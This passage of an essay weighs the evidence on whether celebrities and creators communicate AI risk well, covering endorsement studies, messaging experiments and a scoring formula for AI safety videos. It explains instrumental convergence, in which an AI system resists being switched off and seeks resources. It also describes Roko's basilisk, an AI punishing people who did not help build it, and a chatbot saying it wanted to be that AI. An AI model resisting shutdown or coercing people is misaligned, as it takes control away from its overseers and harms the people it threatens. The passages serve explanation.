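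The extra messages also raised the share of respondents who knew that Indonesia makes its own vaccines, from about 57% to 60%. This matters to Muslims because there was a rumour that vaccines contained pig products, and people know that domestic products are halal. Respondents showed no measurable gain in knowledge of side effects, herbal substitutes or free immunisation at government clinics.

People who saw more of the campaign reported more immunisations among their friends, neighbours and relatives. They may just have talked about the subject more and so heard about immunisations that would have happened anyway. Alatas and colleagues found no effect on whether respondents immunised their own children, but the sample was too small to rule out a large one. Most of the survey results are close to the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the researchers call them suggestive.

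Almost 99% of people surveyed before the campaign thought immunisation was important. The celebrities were repeating advice that the government endorsed and nearly everyone accepted, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a celebrity can convert someone who disagrees.

### Oprah Winfrey and other endorsers

Oprah Winfrey's endorsement of Barack Obama in May 2007 is the best-known case of a celebrity changing how people voted. *Can Celebrity Endorsements Affect Political Outcomes?* (Garthwaite and Moore, 2012) estimates that it gained him 1,015,559 votes in the Democratic primary. That figure is far less certain than it looks, but the gain seems to have at least matched Obama's margin over Hillary Clinton in the contests studied.

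They couldn't randomly assign people to hear Winfrey's endorsement, so they compared counties, expecting it to have more effect where more people subscribed to her magazine. After allowing for race, income and other differences, they found that a 10% higher circulation was associated with a vote share for Obama about 0.34 percentage points higher in states that held primary elections. Turnout was slightly higher too. Using sales of the books Winfrey recommended instead of magazine circulation gave a similar result, and donations to Obama rose more after the endorsement in counties where her magazine was popular.

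Winfrey's readers may have liked Obama anyway, so Garthwaite and Moore tested whether her magazine's circulation predicted the results of his 2004 Senate primary in Illinois, the results of earlier Senate elections, or how liberally members of the House of Representatives voted. It predicted none of these. They also found that readers of similar magazines were, if anything, less likely to support Obama. These are good checks, but they can't rule out something particular to 2008, such as a liking for both Winfrey and Obama among people who had never before had the chance to vote for him.

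Winfrey was also an exceptional celebrity. When she chose *Anna Karenina* for her book club, its sales rose from about 12,000 copies in the previous three months to 643,000 in the next three. Obama was the first candidate she had endorsed. Garthwaite and Moore say that if any celebrity's endorsement has a measurable effect, hers probably does. A campaign that recruits an actor with 200,000 followers can't expect a proportionate share of the million votes attributed to Winfrey's endorsement.

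People are poor judges of whether an endorsement affects them. *Do Political Endorsements Matter?*, a Pew Research Center poll report from before the primary, found that nearly seven in ten Americans said endorsements like Winfrey's would not affect their vote, but 60% thought hers would help Obama. Presumably some people misjudged either their own response or other people's. Asking people in a survey whether Prince Harry has changed anyone's mind about AI would have the same problem.

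By contrast, a 2010 report from North Carolina State University found that endorsements by George Clooney and Angelina Jolie did not help political candidates, according to KQED, a Californian broadcaster. A survey of first-time voters that Wake Forest University (2008) publicised found that close relatives and other respected people seemed to predict voting better than celebrities did. That fits John Sherman's preference for "regular people" over stars, but relatives also share a home and a background with the voter, which makes their influence hard to isolate.

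An endorsement can also repel people. Garthwaite and Moore summarise a field experiment by Arceneaux and Kolodny in which campaigners told Pennsylvania voters that a liberal group had endorsed two Democratic candidates for the state legislature. Republicans who heard this became less likely to vote for the candidates. The endorser was an organisation, but there is no obvious reason why a celebrity with well-known politics would be less likely to repel people.

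AI safety may have more to lose from this than most causes. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, start from the observation that AI is not yet a strongly polarising issue. Many people therefore have no party line on it to follow. If the best-known advocates all came from one side, they might create one. FLI tried to avoid this by recruiting both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, but a conservative who sees only a clip of Rice won't know that FLI recruited Bannon too.

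### DiCaprio's speech and Jolie's operation

In his Oscar acceptance speech on 28 February 2016, Leonardo DiCaprio told 34.5 million viewers that climate change was "the most urgent threat facing our entire species", which is close to what public figures now say about AI. In *Big Data Sensors of Organic Advocacy*, Leas, Althouse and colleagues (2016) measured the reaction by comparing the number of tweets and Google searches with a forecast, based on earlier data, of how many there would have been without the speech.

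More than 250,000 tweets were about climate change or global warming that day, 636% above the forecast and the most the researchers had recorded. Searches for "climate change" were 261% above the forecast. News coverage showed no statistically significant increase, so the public seems to have reacted mainly to the speech itself.

The increase in searches faded quickly, to 78% the next day and 39% four days after the speech. Leas and colleagues also point out that the effect on Twitter was 3.2 times the daily average during the 2015 United Nations climate conference. That comparison favours DiCaprio because it sets his best day against an average over nearly two weeks. The conference probably produced more tweets in total, as well as an international agreement.

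People mostly looked up what he had mentioned. Searches for "hottest year" rose by 342%, but searches for "carbon tax", "electric car" and "solar power", which he did not mention in the speech, stayed at their usual levels. If AI is similar, a celebrity who warns about superintelligence will prompt searches for superintelligence, but not for licensing or chip controls unless they mention those too. Leas and colleagues leave open whether anyone changed their mind or did anything, and some searchers may have wanted to prove him wrong.

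Angelina Jolie influenced more than searches. In May 2013 she revealed that she carried a *BRCA1* gene mutation that greatly raises the risk of breast cancer, and that she had had both breasts removed to prevent it. *The Angelina Jolie effect*, a paper on British cancer services, reports that referrals to genetics and family cancer centres in three Australian states tripled. In Britain the story stayed in the news for weeks, which is rare for a health story. But the national guidelines on familial breast cancer also came out that year and received publicity, so not every extra British referral was due to Jolie.

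Evans, Wisely and colleagues (2015), in *Longer term effects of the Angelina Jolie effect*, found that preventive mastectomies increased among high-risk women at their centre in Manchester after Jolie's announcement. Doctors at this specialist clinic could tell each woman her own risk before she decided, so the increase does not show whether the wider public understood Jolie's risk.

Jolie had advantages that DiCaprio lacked. She was describing her own body and a decision she had already made, so she needed no expertise in genetics to be believable. Her audience could also take a specific step by asking a doctor about a test. Her case is a good argument for celebrities who speak from experience, but nobody has experienced losing control of superintelligence.

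### Experiments on warnings about AI

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a celebrity's warning changes what people believe about AI risk. Researchers have mostly varied the message instead, using different headlines, different themes and, in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), texts that describe AI systems in human or non-human terms.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), the largest of these projects, reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions on one of three topics: existential risks, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that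 they differed in content rather than tone. A control group saw no headlines.

Headlines about existential risk, which take a minute or two to read, made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. The increase was about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. People still rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to test the charge that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, and they found no consistent evidence for it. The second experiment came closest to supporting the charge: readers of existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This result just missed statistical significance after a correction for the large number of tests (*p* = 0.051), and the third experiment didn't reproduce it. In the first experiment, the existential headlines even made people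 rate AI as more capable of causing present harms.

This is fairly strong evidence against distraction in individual readers, at least in the few minutes after they read something. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that the evidence doesn't show what happens to funding or regulators' attention. The evidence also doesn't cover someone who hears about extinction every week for a year.

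It is easier to make people concerned than to get them to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to learn which messages about AI would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and respondents picked the most and the least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk came last overall, but fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds.

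The researchers explain this partly by the way people avoid thinking about their own deaths, and partly by how little an AI takeover resembles anything in their lives. They work largely for the Seismic Foundation, a group that campaigns on AI risk, and one would expect a different result if they had wanted to justify talking about extinction. But the method only ranks the 18 messages against each other, so it doesn't show how many people any of them would move. In focus groups, people who worried a lot about their jobs rarely connected the worry to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

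Trippenbach and colleagues also found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter and the one-sentence statement of 2023, and that searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots in August 2025. Most signatories who dominated those two statements were scientists and executives with far smaller audiences than DiCaprio's, so a celebrity might have prompted more searches. The survey ended on 21 October 2025, the day before FLI published the statement that Prince Harry signed.

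Longer explanations may have larger effects. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard University. The audience's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. People who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most, which is encouraging for efforts to reach newcomers. However, the audience had chosen to attend and began with an unusually high estimate, and there was no comparison group. The result also does not show whether a talk by an actor would change estimates as much.

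Two other experiments come closer to testing whether the messenger matters. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing. The arguments moved opinion by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the AI label did not make them less persuasive. Readers may also care little whether a writer is famous, but this experiment is limited evidence for that because they had no attachment to either supposed writer, and a celebrity's influence comes mostly from the audience's attachment.

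In April 2026, Zhang (2026), in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, assigned 635 Chinese adults to information about AI risk itself from one of six sources: scientists, governments, AI companies, traditional media, an AI system or "science key opinion leaders", people with a large following for talking about science. She measured how credible they found the information, how much they feared AI, and how much they trusted AI and science. This is the nearest anyone has come to testing a creator. Half of the participants read about visible risks and half about invisible ones, so each of the 12 groups had only about 53 people, and the experiment could detect only fairly large differences. A science communicator is also a much more natural authority on AI than an actor or a prince.

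### What carries over to AI risk

The successes in other fields each came with a clear request. Indonesian parents could take a child to a monthly clinic in their neighbourhood, Winfrey's readers could vote for Obama, and Jolie's could ask for a referral. None of them needed to understand much immunology, policy or genetics. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a government prohibition, and ordinary readers can only sign the statement or write to a politician. Team Human's petition has the same limitation.

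Endorsements are also unusually powerful in primary elections. In comments Northwestern University released in 2024, Craig Garthwaite said that voters in the 2008 primary were choosing between people more than between policies. When two candidates want similar things, a friend's recommendation is a reasonable way to decide. But with AI risk, people have to judge a policy and a disputed scientific claim, and Winfrey's liking for someone's character wouldn't help them do either.

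Experts also agree less about AI risk than about vaccines. A health ministry backed the Indonesian celebrities, and any doctor a listener asked would probably have confirmed their advice. Someone who looks into Prince Harry's warning will quickly find that prizewinning computer scientists disagree about it. The more a celebrity prompts people to look into such a warning, the more of this disagreement they will see. That is good for the public's understanding, but it probably makes the celebrity's effect on belief smaller than it was for vaccines.

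The results on attention should apply best to AI risk. DiCaprio's speech is the closest match among these cases, because it got people to search for an abstract, long-term danger that they could do little about. Campaigners should therefore expect a famous supporter to produce a few days of curiosity. They could prepare by having a good explanation ready for people to find and asking the celebrity to name one thing listeners can do. A creator who returns to the subject might sustain that curiosity for longer, but none of these studies followed an audience through repeated appeals by the same person.

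### A test of celebrities on AI risk

Researchers could fill the gap fairly cheaply. They would write a two-minute script about AI risk and have it recorded by a scientist such as Hinton, an actor who signed the 2025 statement, a popular creator and an unknown person. Four groups would each watch one of the recordings, a fifth would read the script without a speaker, and a sixth would watch a video about something else. Half of each of the first five groups would get a version that included the argument's conditions and the disagreement among experts. The researchers could then see whether including them reduces a celebrity's persuasiveness more than a scientist's.

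Researchers would need to ask all participants beforehand which party they support and how they feel about each speaker. If the actor persuaded only his fans, that would suggest parasocial attachment, and if he pushed Republicans away, that would suggest backlash. To have an 80% chance of detecting a small effect, a tenth of a standard deviation, they would need nearly 1,600 people in each group, or about 9,400 in total, which is fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited. Comparisons among fans alone, or between the two versions for a single speaker, would require more people.

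A celebrity's main advantage is that people choose to watch him, and an experiment that makes everyone watch a video would miss this. Some participants should therefore choose from a page of thumbnails. The researchers should measure what participants understood, how worried they are about AI, and how they rank it among other issues. They should also offer a real link for writing to a representative and count how many people use it. They should ask the same questions again a month later, when most of an effect like DiCaprio's would have faded.

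A campaign could also copy the Indonesian design. The Center for AI Safety could ask a random half of Team Human's creators to post about AI in one month and the rest to post in the next. A survey of their followers before the second group posted would show what the first group had changed. Recommendation algorithms make this harder than it was on Twitter in 2015, when followers saw every post in the order it appeared. Many people also follow creators in both groups, which would make the groups harder to compare. But the experiment would measure the effect of real creators on their own audiences, and it would only delay some of the videos by a month.

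## What audiences understand afterwards

People can remember a celebrity's message, worry about it and even act on it without understanding it. Most studies of celebrity messengers measured retweets, searches, votes or worry, so they can't show whether a campaign has to sacrifice accuracy to reach more people. A survey about Angelina Jolie comes closer, because the researchers asked people whether they knew her story and, separately, whether they could make sense of the risk she had described.

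### Jolie's 87%

In her May 2013 article, Jolie wrote that her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. Readers need other numbers to interpret that figure. About 12% of American women develop breast cancer, and inherited mutations cause no more than a tenth of cases, according to Fred Hutch's *Quantifying the 'Angelina Jolie effect'* (2014). Jolie's estimate was high even for a woman with a *BRCA1* mutation, since 55 to 65% of such women are diagnosed by age 70. KQED pointed out that only one or two people in a thousand carry a mutation in *BRCA1* or the related gene *BRCA2*.

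Three weeks after the article, Dina Borzekowski of the University of Maryland and her colleagues surveyed more than 2,500 American adults. Three out of four knew about Jolie's operation, and nearly half of those could recall her estimated risk, according to Newswise's *Awareness of Angelina Jolie's Preventive Mastectomy Not Linked to Greater Knowledge*. But according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Research on the Angelina Jolie Effect*, fewer than 10% of those who knew the story could correctly answer questions about the mutation and a typical person's risk. Many remembered Jolie's risk without knowing the typical risk to compare it with.

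About half of those who knew the story thought that having no family history of cancer gave them a lower risk than average. The researchers counted this as a mistake. People with no family history do have a slightly lower risk, because the average includes people whose relatives have had cancer, but treating this as protection is dangerous, since most breast cancers are not hereditary.

More worryingly, among people who had a close relative with cancer, 39% of those who had heard about Jolie thought their own risk was above average, compared with 59% of those who hadn't. Perhaps Jolie's 87% risk made their own seem ordinary. People weren't randomly assigned to hear the story, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the survey gives no sign that hearing it helped.

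Only 3.4% of those who knew the story had read Jolie's own article, while 61.2% had heard about it from television news and 21.5% from entertainment news. Kalina Kamenova and her colleagues examined 103 newspaper pieces about Jolie's decision and found that they overlooked how rare her situation was, according to Hilda Bastian in PLOS Blogs' *The Angelina Effect and the Mixed Blessing of Celebrities and Risk Awareness*. An actor who adds careful comments to a statement on AI should expect something similar, because most people will hear about the statement from a reporter.

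How much the confusion matters depends on what people do next. The British researchers who studied the extra referrals after Jolie's announcement judged them appropriate. But after the singer Kylie Minogue was diagnosed with breast cancer in her thirties, biopsies surged among Australian women aged 25 to 44 without any increase in the number of cancers found. Bastian thinks the publicity did these women more harm than good, since most were too young to benefit from screening. AI risk has no equivalent of a genetics clinic, where somebody corrects misunderstandings before anyone acts on them. The closest thing is probably a legislator's staff, who would have to work out what the senders of several thousand alarmed emails wanted.

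### Fifteen chains of conversation

A campaign's audience also talks to people who never saw the original message. Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, studied what happens to a warning in such conversations. The topic was triclosan, a common antibacterial agent whose safety is disputed and about which the participants knew practically nothing. One person spent 18 minutes reading six media articles with differing views of triclosan, then discussed it with a second person for as long as they liked. The second person then talked to a third, and so on down a chain of about ten people. The researchers ran 15 of these chains and transcribed every conversation.

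In one typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces of information. Thirteen reached the next conversation, and only three reached the last one, each of them distorted. People also added seven pieces, two of which remained at the end. Different chains drifted towards different subjects, such as Greenpeace protests in one and breast-feeding in another. On average, 53% of what the first speaker in one chain said was missing from the first conversation in another chain. By the tenth position, 87% was missing.

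The researchers marked each sentence as negative, positive or neutral about triclosan, and found that positive statements disappeared faster than negative ones. On their fitted curves, about 24% of the negative statements remained by the tenth position, compared with 11% of the positive ones. Speakers tended to filter the message to suit their own opinions, though the correlation was weak (0.25).

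Listeners then moved towards the tone of what they had heard. Moussaïd and colleagues describe this with a simple rule, in which worry and the alarm in a message both run from 0 to 1:

new worry = old worry + 0.45 × (alarm in the message − old worry)

Someone who starts at 0.4 and hears a message whose opinions are 80% negative would move to 0.58. The line that best fits the data is 0.14 lower, so the real participants ended up somewhat calmer than this. The difference may be an artefact of how prior opinion was measured. Participants had never heard of the chemical, so the researchers asked them beforehand about chemicals in food and cosmetics generally.

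The word "amplification" in the paper's title could mislead, because negative statements also became rarer along the chains and only their share of the opinions grew. The claim that groups end up with more extreme views comes mostly from computer simulations built on the rule above, in which even a balanced message became frightening among worried people. The same mechanism makes a message reassuring among people who weren't worried, so a warning about superintelligence might become a joke about Prince Harry if sceptics passed it along.

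If what happened with triclosan also happens with AI risk, people will probably drop the argument's qualifications first, such as "if it is capable enough" and "some leading scientists disagree", because these make it less alarming. Later, similar experiments suggest that the bias is strongest on subjects people dread, and that showing them the original information again doesn't remove it. People who knew more about the subject were less affected.

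Creators have one advantage here because viewers can send a friend the link to a video, whereas the participants couldn't hand over the articles. The friend gets every qualification in the video if they watch far enough. But people will still describe the video in conversation, where those qualifications can be lost.

### An hour at Harvard

For AI itself, a public event at Harvard in March 2026 is a useful case because the audience heard both a long explanation and objections to it. Nate Soares of MIRI spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Soares also helped evaluate the event, as he and Kestin wrote *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* together.

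The rise in the median estimate of existential risk, from 50% to 70%, overstates how much attendees' views changed. They chose from seven ranges, such as "40–60%", and the paper uses the midpoint of each, so the median rose 20 points by moving up one range. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the 89 people who completed both surveys chose the same range both times.

The self-selected audience started at 50%, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%, although the Harvard version asked people to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded. The poll was anonymous, but without a control group it is hard to tell how many attendees raised their estimates because a higher number was obviously the expected answer.

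A bigger problem is that nobody tested attendees' understanding. One person might have moved to 70% after following every step of the argument, and another because Soares seemed clever and sure of himself. A third might have understood everything and not moved at all. Attendees became more confident in their estimates, especially those who had known little about the subject, whose confidence rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares interpret the general rise in confidence as a sign of greater clarity. It could be, but people also feel more certain after listening to a persuasive speaker for an hour.

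They could easily have checked by asking attendees, in the second survey, to explain an objection Kestin raised and Soares's reply to it. Kestin asked whether language models might be safer than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing and so may grasp human values better. Of the ten attendees who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. Perhaps they found the objections more convincing than the newcomers did, but two people are weak evidence for that.

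### What AI experts know about the argument

Campaigners may be expecting too much of the public, since many people who work on AI don't know the argument either. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI professionals and graduate students, most of them academics, about their knowledge of several AI safety ideas, including instrumental convergence, which is close to the centre of the case for worrying.

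Instrumental convergence is the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. One AI system might aim to prove theorems and another to sell holidays. Neither has been given a wish to survive, but neither could do its job once switched off, so each has a reason to prevent that if it is capable enough. Both would also get more done with extra money and computing power. The argument therefore doesn't require a machine with human motives such as hatred of people or fear of death, but those are the obvious explanations for someone who misses this step.

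According to the survey's abstract, only 21% of the experts had heard of the idea, which overstates their ignorance. In the detailed results, 21% said they knew it well or fairly well, 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name, and the rest knew a little. The experts were still surprisingly unfamiliar with it. Only about 10% of the people Field invited replied, and those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to do so.

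Experts who knew these ideas worried more. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. That may be right, but people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety.

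Field's own experiment offers little support for that explanation. He had each participant read one of four short passages, chosen at random, including one by Stuart Russell and a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Their opinions barely changed. Five minutes of reading may not be enough to change the settled views of people with years of experience.

Recognising a term is also different from understanding the idea. About half of the experts (51%) agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, although most didn't know the name for the argument. A celebrity doesn't need the name to explain the idea either. An actor who explained in a sentence why a machine that sells holidays might resist being switched off would teach viewers more than one who called superintelligence an existential threat.

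### A formula for videos

Funders of online video have tried to put reach and understanding into one number. Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, proposed a score that he had worked out with Austin Chen of the funding site Manifund:

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment of message

Dividing the result by the video's cost gives a score per dollar. The first three terms give the total time people spent watching, and the evaluator has to judge the other three.

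Audience quality is 1 for a random person in the world and usually between 1 and 10. It is higher if viewers are rich, influential or likely to work on AI safety, and Abramovitch suggests that an audience of only the American president might score a billion. Fidelity compares a minute of the video with a minute of an average video by Rob Miles, the AI safety YouTuber, which counts as 1. If the evaluator would trade ten minutes of a video for one minute of Miles, its fidelity is 0.1. Normal values run from 0.01 to 10. Alignment runs from −1 to 1, where 1 is exactly the message the evaluator wants people to hear and −1 is its exact opposite.

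Suppose a singer's 30-second clip about AI gets 10 million views, and people watch 80% of it on average. An hour-long interview gets 200,000 views, and people watch 40%. The clip has 50 times as many views, but the interview has slightly more total viewing time.

The discussion below the forum version, *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, includes some of the values that Abramovitch used for the quality factors. He gave the TikTok clips of Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker who covers AI safety, 2 for audience and 0.1 for fidelity. He gave *Cognitive Revolution*, a podcast of long interviews, 6 and 0.5. Trazzi thought his clips deserved 3 and 0.45. The table applies these values to the two invented videos and sets alignment to 1, assuming that the evaluator fully approves of both messages.

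| | 30-second clip | One-hour interview |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 10,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Average minutes watched | 0.4 | 24 |
| Viewer-minutes | 4,000,000 | 4,800,000 |
| Score with Abramovitch's values | 800,000 | 14,400,000 |
| Score with Trazzi's values for clips | 5,400,000 | 14,400,000 |

The interview scores 18 times as high as the clip with Abramovitch's values, and less than three times as high with Trazzi's. Almost all of the difference comes from judgements about quality rather than viewing time. Trazzi had an obvious interest in a higher score. He first gave his clips a fidelity of 0.9, then halved it after someone objected that people on TikTok mostly scroll past things without much attention. His best clips also run for several minutes, so his values are probably too generous for a 30-second clip.

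Using real data, Abramovitch estimated that good AI safety channels produce between 150 and 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. The best performers were *Cognitive Revolution* and Drew Spartz's channel Species, which both earn money from their audiences, and well-made videos of 5 to 30 minutes. A dollar would buy about 10 ordinary minutes if spent on paying people the world's average wage to watch, and about 8 if spent on a Super Bowl advertisement. Both figures are low even though Abramovitch didn't reduce them for fidelity.

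The ranking of individual channels is much less reliable. Trazzi complained that the estimate of viewing time for his TikTok videos was too low by a factor of ten. Miles calculated that the figures understated his cost-effectiveness by at least a factor of 12, because they overstated his funding and left out his appearances on the channel Computerphile. Chen replied that the funding figure was meant to include the value of Miles's time. Abramovitch was commendably open and invited people to change his numbers, but errors of that size can easily change the ranking.

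The audience score also depends on the goal of the person using it. Abramovitch gave Miles a 12 after asking about 50 people, mostly in San Francisco, which AI safety YouTubers they knew. Everyone mentioned Miles, and three people said they worked in the field because of his videos. That is good evidence for someone who wants to recruit researchers. But someone who thinks everybody is entitled to hear about the risk should count a retired bus driver as much as a student at MIT.

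### What a minute is worth

The formula treats an hour watched by one person as equal to a minute watched by each of 60 people. Michael Dickens, commenting on the forum, thought the hundredth minute matters much less than the first. When he ranked the channels by views per dollar instead, Trazzi's TikTok came first with 217, compared with 36 for the channel AI in Context. Abramovitch replied that nobody changes career because of a one-minute video. He thought extra minutes lose only a little of their value.

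One of Dickens's suggestions was to use the logarithm of viewing time, so that each doubling adds about the same amount. Suppose everyone in the example above watched for the average time, and each viewer counts as the natural logarithm of one plus the minutes watched. Before any adjustment for quality, the clip would score about five times as much as the interview. With Abramovitch's quality values, the interview would still score about three times as much as the clip, but with Trazzi's, the clip would score more than twice as much as the interview. So either video can score higher, depending on choices for which nobody has much evidence.

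Advertising rates provide a little evidence. Spartz said that advertisers pay a tenth to a hundredth as much for a view of a short video as for a view of a long one, because creators of short videos have little influence over what their viewers do. That seems to support Abramovitch, but in the example the interview's average viewer also watches for 60 times as long, so advertisers would be paying roughly the same per minute. Advertisers are also paying for sales, and people can buy a product without understanding how it works.

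In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, Trazzi (2025) argued that funders who want people to act should multiply a video's views by the share of viewers who do what it asks, rather than count viewing time. His best example was a video by the channel Siliconversations, which urged viewers to email their representatives using a tool from the campaign group ControlAI. It had about 80,000 views and led to more than 2,000 emails, or at least one for every 40 views. A ControlAI collaboration with the larger channel Rational Animations had 1.4 million views but, Trazzi believed, led to far fewer emails.

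This is a good measure of whether a video gets people to act, but a worse measure of understanding than viewing time is. The Siliconversations video told viewers that sending the email takes 17 seconds, and they could send it without knowing what misalignment is. Trazzi saw a different limitation, that some videos are the first step towards a career change that takes years and so lead to no immediate action.

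He therefore wanted to compare creators only with others who do the same job, such as introducing newcomers to the subject or informing people who already work in it. He also wanted to give extra credit for filling a gap and for originality. *Writing Doom*, a short film written by Suzy Shepherd, might change somebody's mind more than a fifth video about the *AI 2027* scenario. Both ideas are sensible, but they add two more numbers to guess. If an evaluator is too generous by a factor of two on each judgement, the score is eight times too high with three judgements and 32 times too high with five.

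Trazzi's account of how he learned about *AI 2027* may be more useful than his formula. He listened to a podcast with its authors, read the scenario, watched two videos about it and edited clips from several interviews, and he still thought he was missing much of the research behind it. If he is typical, the value of an extra minute depends on whether the aim is awareness of a risk or understanding of it. Most of the gain in awareness probably comes in the first minute, but viewers may follow the conditions and counterarguments only after hearing the basic case more than once. That favours a creator who returns to the subject over a star who mentions it once, provided the same people keep watching.

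### Scores below zero

A misleading video can do harm, so a good formula should be able to give it a negative score. This formula can do that only if the evaluator objects to the message. An advertisement for building AI as fast as possible would have an alignment close to −1 for someone who wants a slowdown. Fidelity is never negative on Abramovitch's scale, so a video that misinforms people in support of a cause the evaluator favors still gets a positive score.

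Suppose the singer's clip claims that AI will come to hate humanity, that every expert agrees, and that governments must therefore stop its development. An evaluator who wants governments to stop AI development gives the clip 1 for alignment and 0.01 for fidelity, the lowest normal value. With an audience value of 2, the clip scores 80,000. If it misleads twice as many people, its score doubles to 160,000.

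The evaluator could decide that a false argument for a good policy is a bad message and give it −0.5 for alignment, which would make the score −40,000. But a clip with a fidelity of 0.1 would then score −400,000, so clips that explained the subject worse would get smaller penalties.

The formula also subtracts nothing for listeners who decide the subject is silly, the loss that worries supporters of the fidelity model. If Abramovitch extends the formula to books, as he plans, it would give *Superintelligence* a very high score for reaching a reader as rich and influential as Sam Altman, without subtracting anything for any harm done by OpenAI, which Altman co-founded. Abramovitch admits that a viewer's value could in theory be negative but suggests ignoring the possibility.

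Researchers should measure fidelity rather than guess it. They could give the same short quiz to people who had seen a video and to similar people who hadn't, then compare the scores. Lower scores among viewers would mean the video had left them worse informed. The Jolie survey has a result like this. Among people with affected relatives, those who knew her story were 20 percentage points less likely to rate their risk above average. A quiz about AI could cover why a system might resist being switched off, whether it would need to hate people to be dangerous, and whether leading scientists agree about the risk. Funders should report quiz results separately from changes in opinion, because a video can succeed at one and fail at the other.

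Some groups already survey their audiences, but they tend to ask about belief rather than understanding. The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to inform the public through traditional media, counts the people who change their minds about whether AI is an existential risk, so it would count someone convinced by a false argument as a success. Its founder reported that an average of 22% changed their minds.

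A commenter on the forum who makes interactive videos gave a better model, from outside AI, for testing what an audience has learned. He had produced Lifesaver, a game that teaches cardiopulmonary resuscitation, and said that when researchers tested its users six months later, they did 29% better than people trained face to face. The researchers could measure this because there is a correct way to do chest compressions. Nobody knows the right probability of extinction, but researchers could still test whether people understand the argument, because questions about its content have right answers.

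## When musicians and other outsiders address the specialists

Campaigners mostly carry ideas from specialists to the public. A few entertainers have instead told the specialists how they sound to everybody else. The best-documented case is Grimes, a Canadian musician who has three children with Elon Musk. She mixes with both AI engineers and pop fans and has carried ideas between the two groups, sometimes badly by her own account.

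### Roko's basilisk

One of those ideas came from Roko, a user of the forum LessWrong. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* summarises his question as what people should do if they are certain that an all-powerful AI is coming. Suppose this AI would prefer to have existed sooner. It might punish everybody who knew it was possible but didn't help build it, and people who expect the punishment might help out of fear. The threat can't influence someone who has never heard of it, so the AI would have no reason to punish that person. Hearing the idea puts people in danger, which is why it is named after the basilisk, a mythical serpent that kills with a glance.

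An obvious objection is that punishing people can't make the AI exist any earlier, so the AI would gain nothing by carrying out the threat. The usual answer comes from unorthodox theories of rational choice that LessWrong users liked to discuss. If people today can predict how the AI will decide, its disposition to punish could affect what they do now, although nothing travels back in time.

The argument requires the AI to have enormous power, to care about when it was built and to reason in this unusual way. People today would also have to predict its decision accurately and give in to the threat. Both are doubtful, since nobody can work out the intentions of a machine that doesn't exist yet, and threatening people who ignore threats is pointless. A different AI might also punish those who had helped its rival, in which case a frightened person couldn't use the argument to decide what to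 do. The ordinary case for worrying about misalignment doesn't depend on any of this, because a system with the wrong aims could be dangerous without caring who had supported it.

Grimes used the idea in her 2018 song "We Appreciate Power", in which a girl group makes propaganda for AI. Her label, 4AD, said in a press release that the North Korean band Moranbong inspired the song. In the same release, the label promised that future AI overlords would notice who had listened and be "less likely to delete your offspring", Business Insider reported.

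The pop version keeps the threat but drops all its conditions. The joke is that listening to a song replaces years of work on AI. This works as satire of propaganda, but a newcomer could easily conclude that people who fear AI expect a vengeful machine to check who was loyal. In a 2023 profile, TIME noted that some fans had thought the singer was being flippant, then described her as having "doubled down in her devotion to potential future AI overlords".

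The basilisk also became celebrity gossip. According to Halabian in *Grimes Has A Message For All The Communists Out There*, Musk was about to tweet the pun "Rococo's Basilisk" when he found that Grimes had already made it, which is how their relationship began. Later her assistant trained a chatbot on her interviews and messages, and it said it wanted to be Roko's basilisk. Grimes told Mike Solana in *BASE REALITY*, an interview from early 2023, that she used to talk about existential risk more, "kind of irresponsibly", and that the chatbot had probably learned it from her.

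### The March 2023 debate

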